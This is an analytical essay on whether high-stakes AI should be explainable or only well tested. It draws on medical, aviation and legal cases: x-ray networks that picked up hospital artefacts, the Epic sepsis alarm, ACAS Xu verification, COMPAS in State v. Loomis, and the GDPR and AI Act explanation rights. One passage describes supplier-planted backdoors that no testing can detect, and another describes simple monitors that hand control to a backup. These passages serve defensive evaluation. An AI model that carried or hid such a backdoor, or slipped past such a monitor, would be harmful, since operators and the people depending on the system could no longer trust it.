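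The effect of time pressure is less clear, because most of these experiments took place away from busy wards. In one of the few studies with real patients, 45 emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses after receiving an accurate model's readings of chest x-rays with heat maps during the COVID-19 pandemic. In another, clinicians at three hospitals graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately when explanations appeared during the scan. Ud Din and colleagues, who report both studies, attribute the difference to the setting, the specialty and the design of the explanation, so the two results don't show how much time pressure contributed.

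If an explanation takes 20 seconds to verify and an air traffic controller has only 10, she can't use it as a check, and its main effect may be to make the advice more persuasive. Evidence from radiologists, who can look at a scan twice, is therefore not a good reason to expect explanations to help controllers or soldiers choosing targets. Outside medicine, explanations may not help even when people have more time. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of payment-fraud analysts by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues (2021) as evidence that explanations sometimes worsen the joint performance of people and models.

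### A trial of oversight

Ud Din and colleagues call for large, preregistered, multi-hospital trials that include deliberately incorrect outputs and measure what clinicians do. To settle the dispute over explainability, such a trial would need the three groups suggested earlier for comparing accuracy (a black box, a readable model and no model) and a fourth that uses the black box with an explanation. A fifth group could receive the black box with a plain statement of when it tends to fail, which those who put reliability first expect to be enough.

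The trial should report separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they reject wrong ones, because an average can hide a gain in one and a loss in the other. It should also record how long each decision took and compare junior with senior staff. The share of wrong outputs should be close to what clinicians would see in practice, because people who know that half the advice is bad may stay more alert than anyone can for months with a model that is nearly always right.

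The trial would be expensive because, at realistic error rates, it would need thousands of cases. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors people reject, researchers would need nearly 400 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. If the model is wrong one time in ten, that means nearly 4,000 cases per group, and more if the same clinician tends to repeat the same mistake. Jin's neurosurgeons saw three wrong answers each, or at most 105 in all. The trial would also have to last long enough to show whether people stop reading the explanations once the novelty wears off, a question none of the 51 studies examined.

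## Can testing replace understanding when conditions change or an attacker interferes?

People who put reliability first, as London does, would let doctors use an opaque model once trials had shown that it works. But a trial only measures how often a model fails on cases like those in the trial. That failure rate may not hold if the hospital buys new scanners, a new disease arrives or an attacker feeds the model misleading data. Advocates of readable models argue that people who understand a model can foresee how it will behave in such conditions. Those who put reliability first can reply that engineers who can't read a model can still test it more widely, prove that certain failures are impossible or add a backup.

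### An x-ray network that recognised the hospital

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers look for its effects through external validation, which means testing the model on data from places or times not used in its development. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues did this with networks that read chest x-rays. They knew of no earlier study of this kind in radiology. They trained one network on x-rays from both the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on new x-rays.

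| Source of the test x-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training data | 0.815 |

The network did at least as well in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, as at either of the hospitals whose x-rays it was trained on. The Indiana figure is uncertain, because only 39 of those x-rays showed pneumonia. The higher AUC of 0.931 for the two training hospitals combined may reflect the difference in how common pneumonia was at each. About 34% of the Mount Sinai x-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai x-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, would have an AUC of 0.861.

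Zech and colleagues suspected that their network was partly doing this, so they trained a second network to identify which hospital each x-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the x-rays from the two training hospitals. Heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

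The best evidence came from an experiment in which the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of two hospitals. When it was equally common at both, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on mixed x-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 on x-rays from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed x-rays and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

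Testing therefore found the fault, and a further test established its cause. The heat maps came later and described the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. Looking through the x-rays by hand was more useful because it revealed that Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from its wards, and that its stored images had inverted colours and text marking the scanner as portable.

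Rudin cites this x-ray network in favour of inspection because she says it was picking up the word "portable". Zech and colleagues claimed only that a pneumonia network could learn to rely on signs of a portable scanner, so their study is weaker evidence for inspection than she suggests.

They also describe a fault that external validation could easily miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an x-ray than the collapse. A network that learned to look for tubes might score well at every hospital, because hospitals everywhere use them. It could miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. As with the asthma error, the mistake would improve the network's score on the usual tests. A test on untreated patients would expose it, but someone would have to think of running one.

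Expectations have changed since 2018. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) calls external validation the minimum for clinical credibility, and warns that success at one outside hospital does not guarantee success at another. Performance can also change over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) reports that a network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger, more recent set of x-rays.

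A good score on outside data can also mislead. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* (2021) reports that a pneumonia network did better on outside x-rays than on those from its own dataset. This happened because the human readers had agreed more often about the outside x-rays, which presumably included fewer doubtful cases.

### What happened to the Epic sepsis alarm

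Hundreds of US hospitals were already using a sepsis alarm from Epic, a health-records company, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The alarm sounded in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

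Much of the gap came from different definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team ignored any warning that came after a clinician had acted. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model also used antibiotics as an input. It was therefore partly predicting what doctors already suspected, like the imagined alarm that relied on lactate tests.

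This case is an argument against secrecy more than against complexity, though people often cite it against complex models. The first version of the alarm was a form of logistic regression, which an expert could have read if Epic had published it. A doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs might well have asked why the alarm relied on someone having already prescribed them.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees and is much harder to read. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

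| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, when the alarm catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The less readable version did better at every site, which shows that a developer can repair a faulty model without making it readable. Its complexity may not explain the improvement, because Epic had also corrected problems in its method and each site had adjusted the new version to its own past patients.

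The second version still needs testing at every hospital that installs it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its nurses far too many alerts. The result also depends on whether the tester evaluates whole hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 for stays but 0.62 for predictions, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

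Organisations also have to act on what good tests find. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Failures too rare to test for

Sepsis alarms fail often enough for a hospital to measure their failure rate. Aircraft software may need a failure rate below one per billion hours, which is too low for testing to establish.

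Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and it passes n independent trials without a failure. The largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 3%.

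Engineers would need three billion flight hours without a failure to show through testing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and strictly the count would restart whenever someone changed the software.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If a system exactly met this target, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

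They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and to extrapolate. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first correction and 0.08% after the sixth. For the six programs they studied, it would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find just the last bug that had to be fixed before the predicted failure rate met the target. The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This works for a program that receives one input a month, which a tester could check in 16 days at ten inputs a second. It doesn't help with flight-control software, which already receives ten or more inputs a second. Somebody also has to determine whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

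Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". This is a serious problem for approving an aircraft or a nuclear reactor on tests alone. It matters less in most of medicine, where a few thousand patients are enough to measure an error rate of one in ten. No drug has to meet a target of one failure in a billion, so London's comparison with drugs fits hospitals much better than aircraft.

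The argument also applies to readable models. Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary software, which programmers can read, and reading a program doesn't produce a failure rate either. But engineers can reason about a program they understand, and sometimes prove that it will never do a particular thing.

### Proof without readability

Engineers can prove some facts about a neural network even when nobody can explain how it reaches its outputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers worked out the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored it in a table. The table was too large for the memory of an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

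In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford wrote a program that checks such networks against rules. Each of the 300 units in a network either passes on the number it has calculated (active) or outputs zero (inactive). Once the program has fixed which units are active, the network is a linear formula, and the program can determine whether any input makes the network break the rule. There are about 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, so the program must rule out most of them without checking each one. The team proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The program also found an encounter in which a network broke a different rule.

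Such a proof covers every possible input within the stated range, including encounters that would occur once in a trillion hours. But someone must first write the rule in numbers, which engineers can do for "near and approaching from the left" but nobody can do for pneumonia in terms of pixels. Large networks are also harder to verify, and the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had almost seven million parameters. Because the proof covers only the network's advice, a faulty sensor, a rounding error in the aircraft's computer or a turn that comes too late needs separate analysis.

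### A simple system that can take over

Another approach lets the opaque model act only while a simple monitor determines that doing so is safe. A neural network might steer a drone while the monitor repeatedly checks whether an ordinary turn could still avoid every nearby aircraft. If the margin becomes too small, a simple backup program takes control and makes the turn.

Combining a tested network with a thoroughly analysed monitor and backup can support a much stronger claim than testing alone. Suppose the network fails in at most one encounter in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30,000 encounters without a failure. Suppose also that engineers, after thorough analysis, put the chance of any fault in the monitor or backup at only one in 1,000. The chance that the network and these safeguards both fail in a given encounter is then at most one in ten million, provided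 such a fault doesn't make the network more likely to fail.

The one-in-1,000 figure is a judgement about the quality of the analysis, so the claim still depends on people understanding part of the system. A second neural network wouldn't be an adequate backup, because an encounter that confuses one network might also confuse the other. Butler and Finelli warn that engineers can't assume separately written programs fail independently, and that no feasible experiment could show that they do at such low failure rates.

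The arrangement also requires a safe and simple action for the backup to take. A drone can turn away and a relay can cut the power, although cutting power to a hospital can cause harm. No simple program can take over the diagnosis of an x-ray, so the backup there is a doctor, who has the weaknesses found in the experiments on oversight. The monitor must also react early enough for the backup to work. If it often reacts too early, the backup does most of the flying and the network adds little.

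### Noticing unfamiliar cases

Software can also compare each new case with the training data and refuse to give an output, or alert a person, when the case looks unusual. This addresses Rudin's warning that a model may make predictions about cases very different from any in its database, or become much less accurate when a hospital buys new x-ray equipment. Such a detector should also have flagged patients with normal heart rates, which Caruana's pneumonia dataset lacked.

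But a model can be right about an unusual case. The network that identified hospitals recognised about 96% of the x-rays from Indiana, so a detector could probably have flagged most of them as coming from somewhere new. Those alerts would have been useless to the doctors, because the pneumonia network worked about as well there as at its own hospitals. A dangerous case can also look ordinary. An asthmatic patient with pneumonia resembled many patients in the training data, and the model's mistake came from what it had learned from those patients.

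### Watching the model after release

Hospitals can keep checking a model's predictions against what happens to patients, as London asks. This can reveal a change that nobody predicted. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to do it routinely. Data on outcomes may also be unavailable, and tracking only the model's inputs may miss a change that matters to patients.

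Even with perfect records, the results can mislead, because doctors act on the predictions. If an alarm correctly predicts sepsis and a doctor prevents it, the record shows a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how such treatment distorts the outcomes hospitals use to evaluate a model.

The opposite error, in which a harmful model tests well, is worse. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its AUC rises. They imagine a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all patients with a certain advanced cancer. To avoid overtreatment, it starts using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer. But fast-growing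 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it helps most.

The following invented figures, for 100 patients of each kind, show the effect.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

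Twenty more patients die, and the model appears to have improved because its predictions came true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In that setting, they also show that if a model's percentages are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model has made no difference to outcomes. For example, if 42% of a group died before doctors used the model, 42% still die afterwards.

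Reading the radiotherapy model wouldn't reveal this problem either, even though it has a single input and anyone could understand it. The hospital needed to know how the treatment affects each kind of tumour, which takes a trial or good medical knowledge.

### When an opponent chooses the input

Test results are a reliable guide to performance only if the test cases resemble the cases in use, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that don't. Suppose a model fails only on a pattern that occurs once in a trillion ordinary inputs. A billion random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, but an attacker who knows the pattern can produce it on the first attempt.

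A weakness in an AI model may be an accident of training, or somebody may have planted it. *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a review of AI in critical infrastructure that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that a US Department of Energy assessment listed attacks on AI models and tampering by suppliers among the main risks to the energy sector. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a weakness that no feasible amount of testing will find. In some types of model, even an expert who can examine every parameter cannot detect it.

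This is a strong reason to prefer a very simple model when the buyer doesn't trust the supplier. A buyer can read every rule in a list of three, so the supplier can't hide a fourth. This advantage shrinks as the model grows. A prototype network relies on an ordinary deep network to judge similarity, and a supplier could hide a weakness there because nobody can read that part.

The usual argument for secrecy is that an opponent who can read a model will know how to evade it. If a bank published a rule that it checks every payment above $10,000, criminals would send $9,900. Rudin doubts that this generally justifies secrecy. If people can game a score, she argues, the score was probably measuring the wrong thing. A good credit score should improve only when someone becomes a better borrower, in which case publishing the formula benefits everyone. Some scores are also hard to game because they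 use facts that people can't change, such as age and past arrests.

Her reply works for borrowers but not for an enemy. A tank crew that learns which features a recognition system looks for can cover them up without making the tank any less dangerous. The system's designers would like to find a feature that no crew can hide, but there may not be one.

Even so, the need for secrecy doesn't justify using a model that its own operators can't understand. An air force can classify a readable model so that only its own engineers can study it. Complexity is a poor substitute for secrecy, because an attacker who can run a model many times can learn a lot about its weaknesses without understanding how it works. A readable model would still do more damage if it leaked, since an enemy could use the stolen rules immediately. An air force that expected leaks would have to weigh that damage against the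 risk of a hidden weakness in a model from an outside supplier.

### Faults that only a reader would find

The asthma error is the best example of a fault that someone found by reading a model. But one example can't show how often reading finds faults, and nobody gave a second team the same time to look for them by testing.

A fair comparison would start with models that had already passed external validation at several hospitals. One team could read each model or its explanations, while another could only run the model, on any cases it chose. Both would have the same time and access to doctors, and each would list the faults it suspected. The organisers would plant a known number of faults in advance and check every other suspected fault on new data. For the chest-tube problem, they could use x-rays taken before treatment.

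They would also have to count false suspicions, because some oddities, like the jumps in the pneumonia model's age graph, may not be errors. A team of readers that reported 50 suspicions, of which two were real, would have given the hospital a lot of unnecessary checking to do. For security uses, a separate group should plant the weaknesses and try to hide them from both teams, because a deliberately hidden fault may be much harder to find than one left by accident in training.

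## Are people owed reasons for decisions made about them?

Suppose tests had shown that a risk score predicted reoffending better than any judge. A defendant refused bail because of the score could accept those results and still object that nobody would tell him why it rated him dangerous. His objection is that the court used its power over him without giving him a reason he can answer. More testing wouldn't resolve this, and neither would an interpretable model that the court kept secret.

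### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their conduct to the rules. In her account, an interest supports a right if it is weighty and widely shared, if something regularly threatens it, and if protecting it requires limits on decision-makers that are not too burdensome. She applies this to hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid, such as courts, and argues that opacity seriously threatens the interest there.

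She wants both causal and normative explanations. A causal explanation might be that three missed court dates put the defendant above the limit for bail. He could reply that one was a clerk's mistake, or make sure he attends next time. A normative explanation would give the reason missed dates count, for instance that they suggest he may flee. He could then reply that he was in hospital on those days.

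The defendant needs to know what produced a result to contest it, but to plan he also needs the rules to stay the same. If the court retrains its model every month, a true explanation may be out of date before he can act on it.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. One reason for doubt is that an explanation is often only a means to something else. A defendant wants the court to correct its error, and a second judge could do that by examining the case afresh, without knowing how the score worked. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale similarly argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want action more than an explanation.

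A fresh review is valuable, but the experiments on oversight suggest that a reviewer who sees the score may simply follow it. A defendant who doesn't know what the score was based on also can't tell the reviewer what to check.

Vredenburgh's argument applies only if explanations don't require giving up too much, so the accuracy of readable models matters. If they predict reoffending about as well as black boxes, as Rudin reports, courts can explain bail decisions with little loss of accuracy. Vredenburgh's argument is harder to apply to x-rays, where a fully readable model might miss many more diseases.

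### A patient who gets only an answer

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine a patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live another six months, until her granddaughter is born. Her doctor would choose chemotherapy, but an algorithm that gets better results than doctors on average recommends palliative care without an explanation, and the doctor follows it.

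The algorithm is designed to maximize quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that counts a year of poor health as less than a full year. Suppose chemotherapy would give Alice seven months at 40% of full quality, and palliative care four months at 80%. The algorithm would recommend palliative care, which gives 3.2 adjusted months rather than 2.8, even though only chemotherapy would keep her alive until the birth. Alternatively, the algorithm may have predicted that she would die before the birth even with chemotherapy, in which case she might want palliative care. She can't tell from the recommendation alone which of these reasons led to it.

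Muralidharan and colleagues call this "machine paternalism", because it takes patients back to a time when doctors decided what was good for them. They don't think a correct recommendation is enough. A doctor who says "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years" may well know what Alice wants, and she may have good reason to believe him, but he has still made the decision for her.

Muralidharan and colleagues' argument gives little support to Rudin's call for interpretable models, because Alice could learn exactly how the algorithm weighed her blood tests and still not know whether chemotherapy suited her. They instead want models that represent values explicitly, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. They doubt that feeding a patient's preferences into a black box would work, because events like a birth are hard to program in.

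A simpler remedy would be to have the model predict outcomes instead of recommending a treatment. The doctor could then tell Alice her chance of being alive in six months with each option, and how ill the chemotherapy would probably make her. She could apply her own values to these estimates even if they came from a black box. This would resolve the objection about paternalism, but not Chan's objection that the doctor can't say which facts about Alice led to the estimates.

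### Reasons for the patient who loses out

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept London's comparison with lithium if health outcomes are all that matters. But they point out that medicine also involves relations between people, and that some decisions favour one patient over another. Respecting the patient who loses out requires giving her a reason that she should accept, or at least recognise as relevant. They suggest that a black box's calculation can't be such a reason, because nobody can follow or evaluate it.

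The philosopher Seth Lazar applies a similar standard to public power in general. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, he argues that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power and to challenge that use if necessary. Opaque systems may make this impossible.

A hospital can justify a decision without explaining the model's inner workings. It could tell a patient who was passed over for a kidney that it gives kidneys to those likely to gain the most years of life, that the model predicts this better than its doctors do, and that an independent auditor checks the predictions every year. Citizens could assess this policy and argue that time on the waiting list should count for more.

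This justifies the policy, but it doesn't show that the hospital applied it correctly to this patient. A driver who fails a breath test doesn't need to understand the device, because a blood test can check the result. Nobody can test how many years a patient would have gained from a kidney she never received. She would at least need to see the data the hospital entered about her and know how reliable the model is for patients like her.

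### What two citizens' juries chose

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked members of the public to choose between accuracy and explanation. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry. The organisers chose jurors to resemble the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment, and to hold a similar range of views on automated decisions. Jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four uses of AI in small groups and voted anonymously.

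The four uses were diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and judging whether offenders would reoffend. The table gives the combined votes for three imaginary systems.

| System | Stroke | Kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
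| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Jurors said that an accurate diagnosis saves lives, and that patients rarely ask how a doctor diagnosed a stroke. They thought an explanation could show job applicants and offenders how to improve, and they worried more about biased data in these cases than in diagnosis. The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly among the systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

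The vote on kidneys is surprising, because a donated kidney is the kind of scarce resource for which Babic and colleagues would give up some accuracy to get an interpretable model. One juror compared a match to winning the lottery, where all you need to know is that you have won. That comparison makes sense for the patient who gets the kidney but overlooks the patient who doesn't. However, the jurors had heard from a patient waiting for a donor, so they had some reason to think about both.

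Van der Veer and colleagues also assumed that more explanation means less accuracy, and they chose accuracy levels that would offer a clear choice but did not necessarily match real systems. Readable models seem to lose little accuracy in predicting reoffending, so the 8 jurors who chose the unexplained system for that task might not have had to give up an explanation. The witnesses also differed between cases, with the health cases including people whom the decisions would affect and the others using people who would use the systems.

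*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* instead had participants use a slider to set their preferred balance between accuracy and explainability for several uses of AI. These participants, too, were told that more accurate systems are often less explainable.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that rules on explanation should differ between fields. But a majority vote is a better way to choose a hospital's model than to decide what one patient may ask. Even in the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for an individual to get an explanation. A hospital could use the more accurate model for everyone and still offer explanations to patients who ask, provided the explanations were true.

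### Sentenced with a secret score

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

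Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method secret and he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the score came from his own answers and from public records, which he could check, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

The court did bar judges from using the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that include the score to carry a warning to judges that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it unfairly rates minority defendants as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

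Loomis could therefore correct a wrong entry, but he couldn't argue that a correct one counted for too much. If the score had given frequent changes of address as much weight as a past assault, he would never have found out. The warnings don't solve this, because a judge who reads them knows to be careful but still doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low for the defendant in front of her.

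### What "the logic involved" means in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person may ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding.

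The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and supplied a score that made her credit look very good. An expert for the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result.

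The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. But the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

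This is a counterfactual explanation, so a post-hoc explanation can satisfy the GDPR. It would have to be true of the model in use, since the Court referred to what the company had "actually applied". An approximation like LIME is therefore risky. A readable model doesn't guarantee compliance, since merely sending customers its regression equation would probably not be enough. The ruling restricts the choice of model only in that a company can't lawfully make such decisions with a model it can't explain.

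The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court found Austria's general rule against access in such cases incompatible with the GDPR. If Wisconsin had used a similar procedure, a judge could have examined the COMPAS formula even if Loomis could not.

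Most medical AI advises a doctor, so its output is usually not a decision "based solely" on automated processing. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital whose doctors approve whatever the model recommends.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

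The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help. Under Article 86, someone affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

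Article 86 applies only to systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the sorting of emergency calls. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because that list includes it, so Article 86 would not cover the Seoul pneumonia network.

The start date is unclear. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

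Article 86 is separate from the Act's duties on developers and users of high-risk systems, so the right to an explanation may formally have begun in August 2026. But an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles this, people can't count on having the right before December 2027.

Article 86 doesn't restrict the choice of model. A post-hoc explanation would probably satisfy it, and an organisation might be able to provide even less. It could tell a job applicant that software had ranked her low for lack of experience and that a manager had then rejected her, without explaining how the software calculated the ranking.

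### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law has an unusually specific duty to give reasons, even though a refused loan rarely endangers anyone's life or liberty. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must be able to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders usually give up to four reasons, such as card balances too high compared with the credit limit. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but they needn't explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

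In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance on applying this duty to AI. FedFin (2022) reported that lenders remained responsible for giving reasons even when they had no control over the model that determined the result. Under the guidance, lenders also could not use an algorithm so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. Among the rules discussed here, this comes closest to restricting the choice of model. The duty to give reasons is in Regulation B itself, so it doesn't depend on the guidance.

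A lender can meet the duty with a post-hoc explanation if it can show that the stated reasons are accurate. For instance, SHAP could identify high balances as the main reason for a refusal. But because of the limits of SHAP described earlier, an applicant who pays off her cards might still be refused.

The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One abolishes the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral-looking rule for excluding a disproportionate share of a protected group. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) condemns the amendments as a whole. Applicants can still learn why a lender refused them, but this is less useful for contesting the decision because they now have less scope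 under the regulation to argue that the reason is discriminatory.

### Critical decisions outside these rights

The two European rights leave out many of the decisions on which lives and security depend.

| Decision | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor weighs a network's estimate and sends a patient home | No, because the doctor decides | Usually no, because the network is a medical device |
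| A dispatcher uses software to rank emergency calls | No, if the dispatcher really decides | Yes |
| A court considers a risk score in sentencing | No, because separate EU rules cover criminal justice | Probably, unless another law restricts it |
| Software cuts off a faulty power line | No, because it makes no decision about a person | No, because Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure |
| An army uses software to choose a target | No, because the GDPR doesn't cover national defence | No, because the AI Act excludes purely military systems |

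National security agencies are exempt in much the same way as armies. Police must follow separate data protection rules, which restrict fully automated decisions but give suspects a weaker claim to an explanation.

The earlier argument for keeping a model secret from an enemy also applies to suspects, because a suspect who learns why software flagged him may destroy the evidence. But an inspector or judge with security clearance could examine the explanation in private, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets.

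The exemption for power lines is easier to defend, because a relay doesn't assess any individual. A household that loses electricity has no personal data to correct or conduct to change. It needs a public investigation into why the relay failed, and the investigating engineers will need a more detailed explanation than either European right would give a customer.

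## Can large language models be built to be explainable?

The models discussed so far mostly take a table or an image and return a single estimate. A large language model can summarise a patient's notes, answer a question about a drug or write a computer program. It has billions of parameters, and developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic, which develops a model called Claude, concedes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it doesn't understand how its models do most of the things they do.

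### Where no readable alternative exists

Rudin's proposed ban covers black boxes only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Leonelli argues that language models have removed the choice of an interpretable model in many fields, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." No existing rule list can read forty pages of notes and write a discharge summary, so the ban would have no effect on that task. A hospital that insisted on an interpretable model would have to go back to writing summaries by hand.

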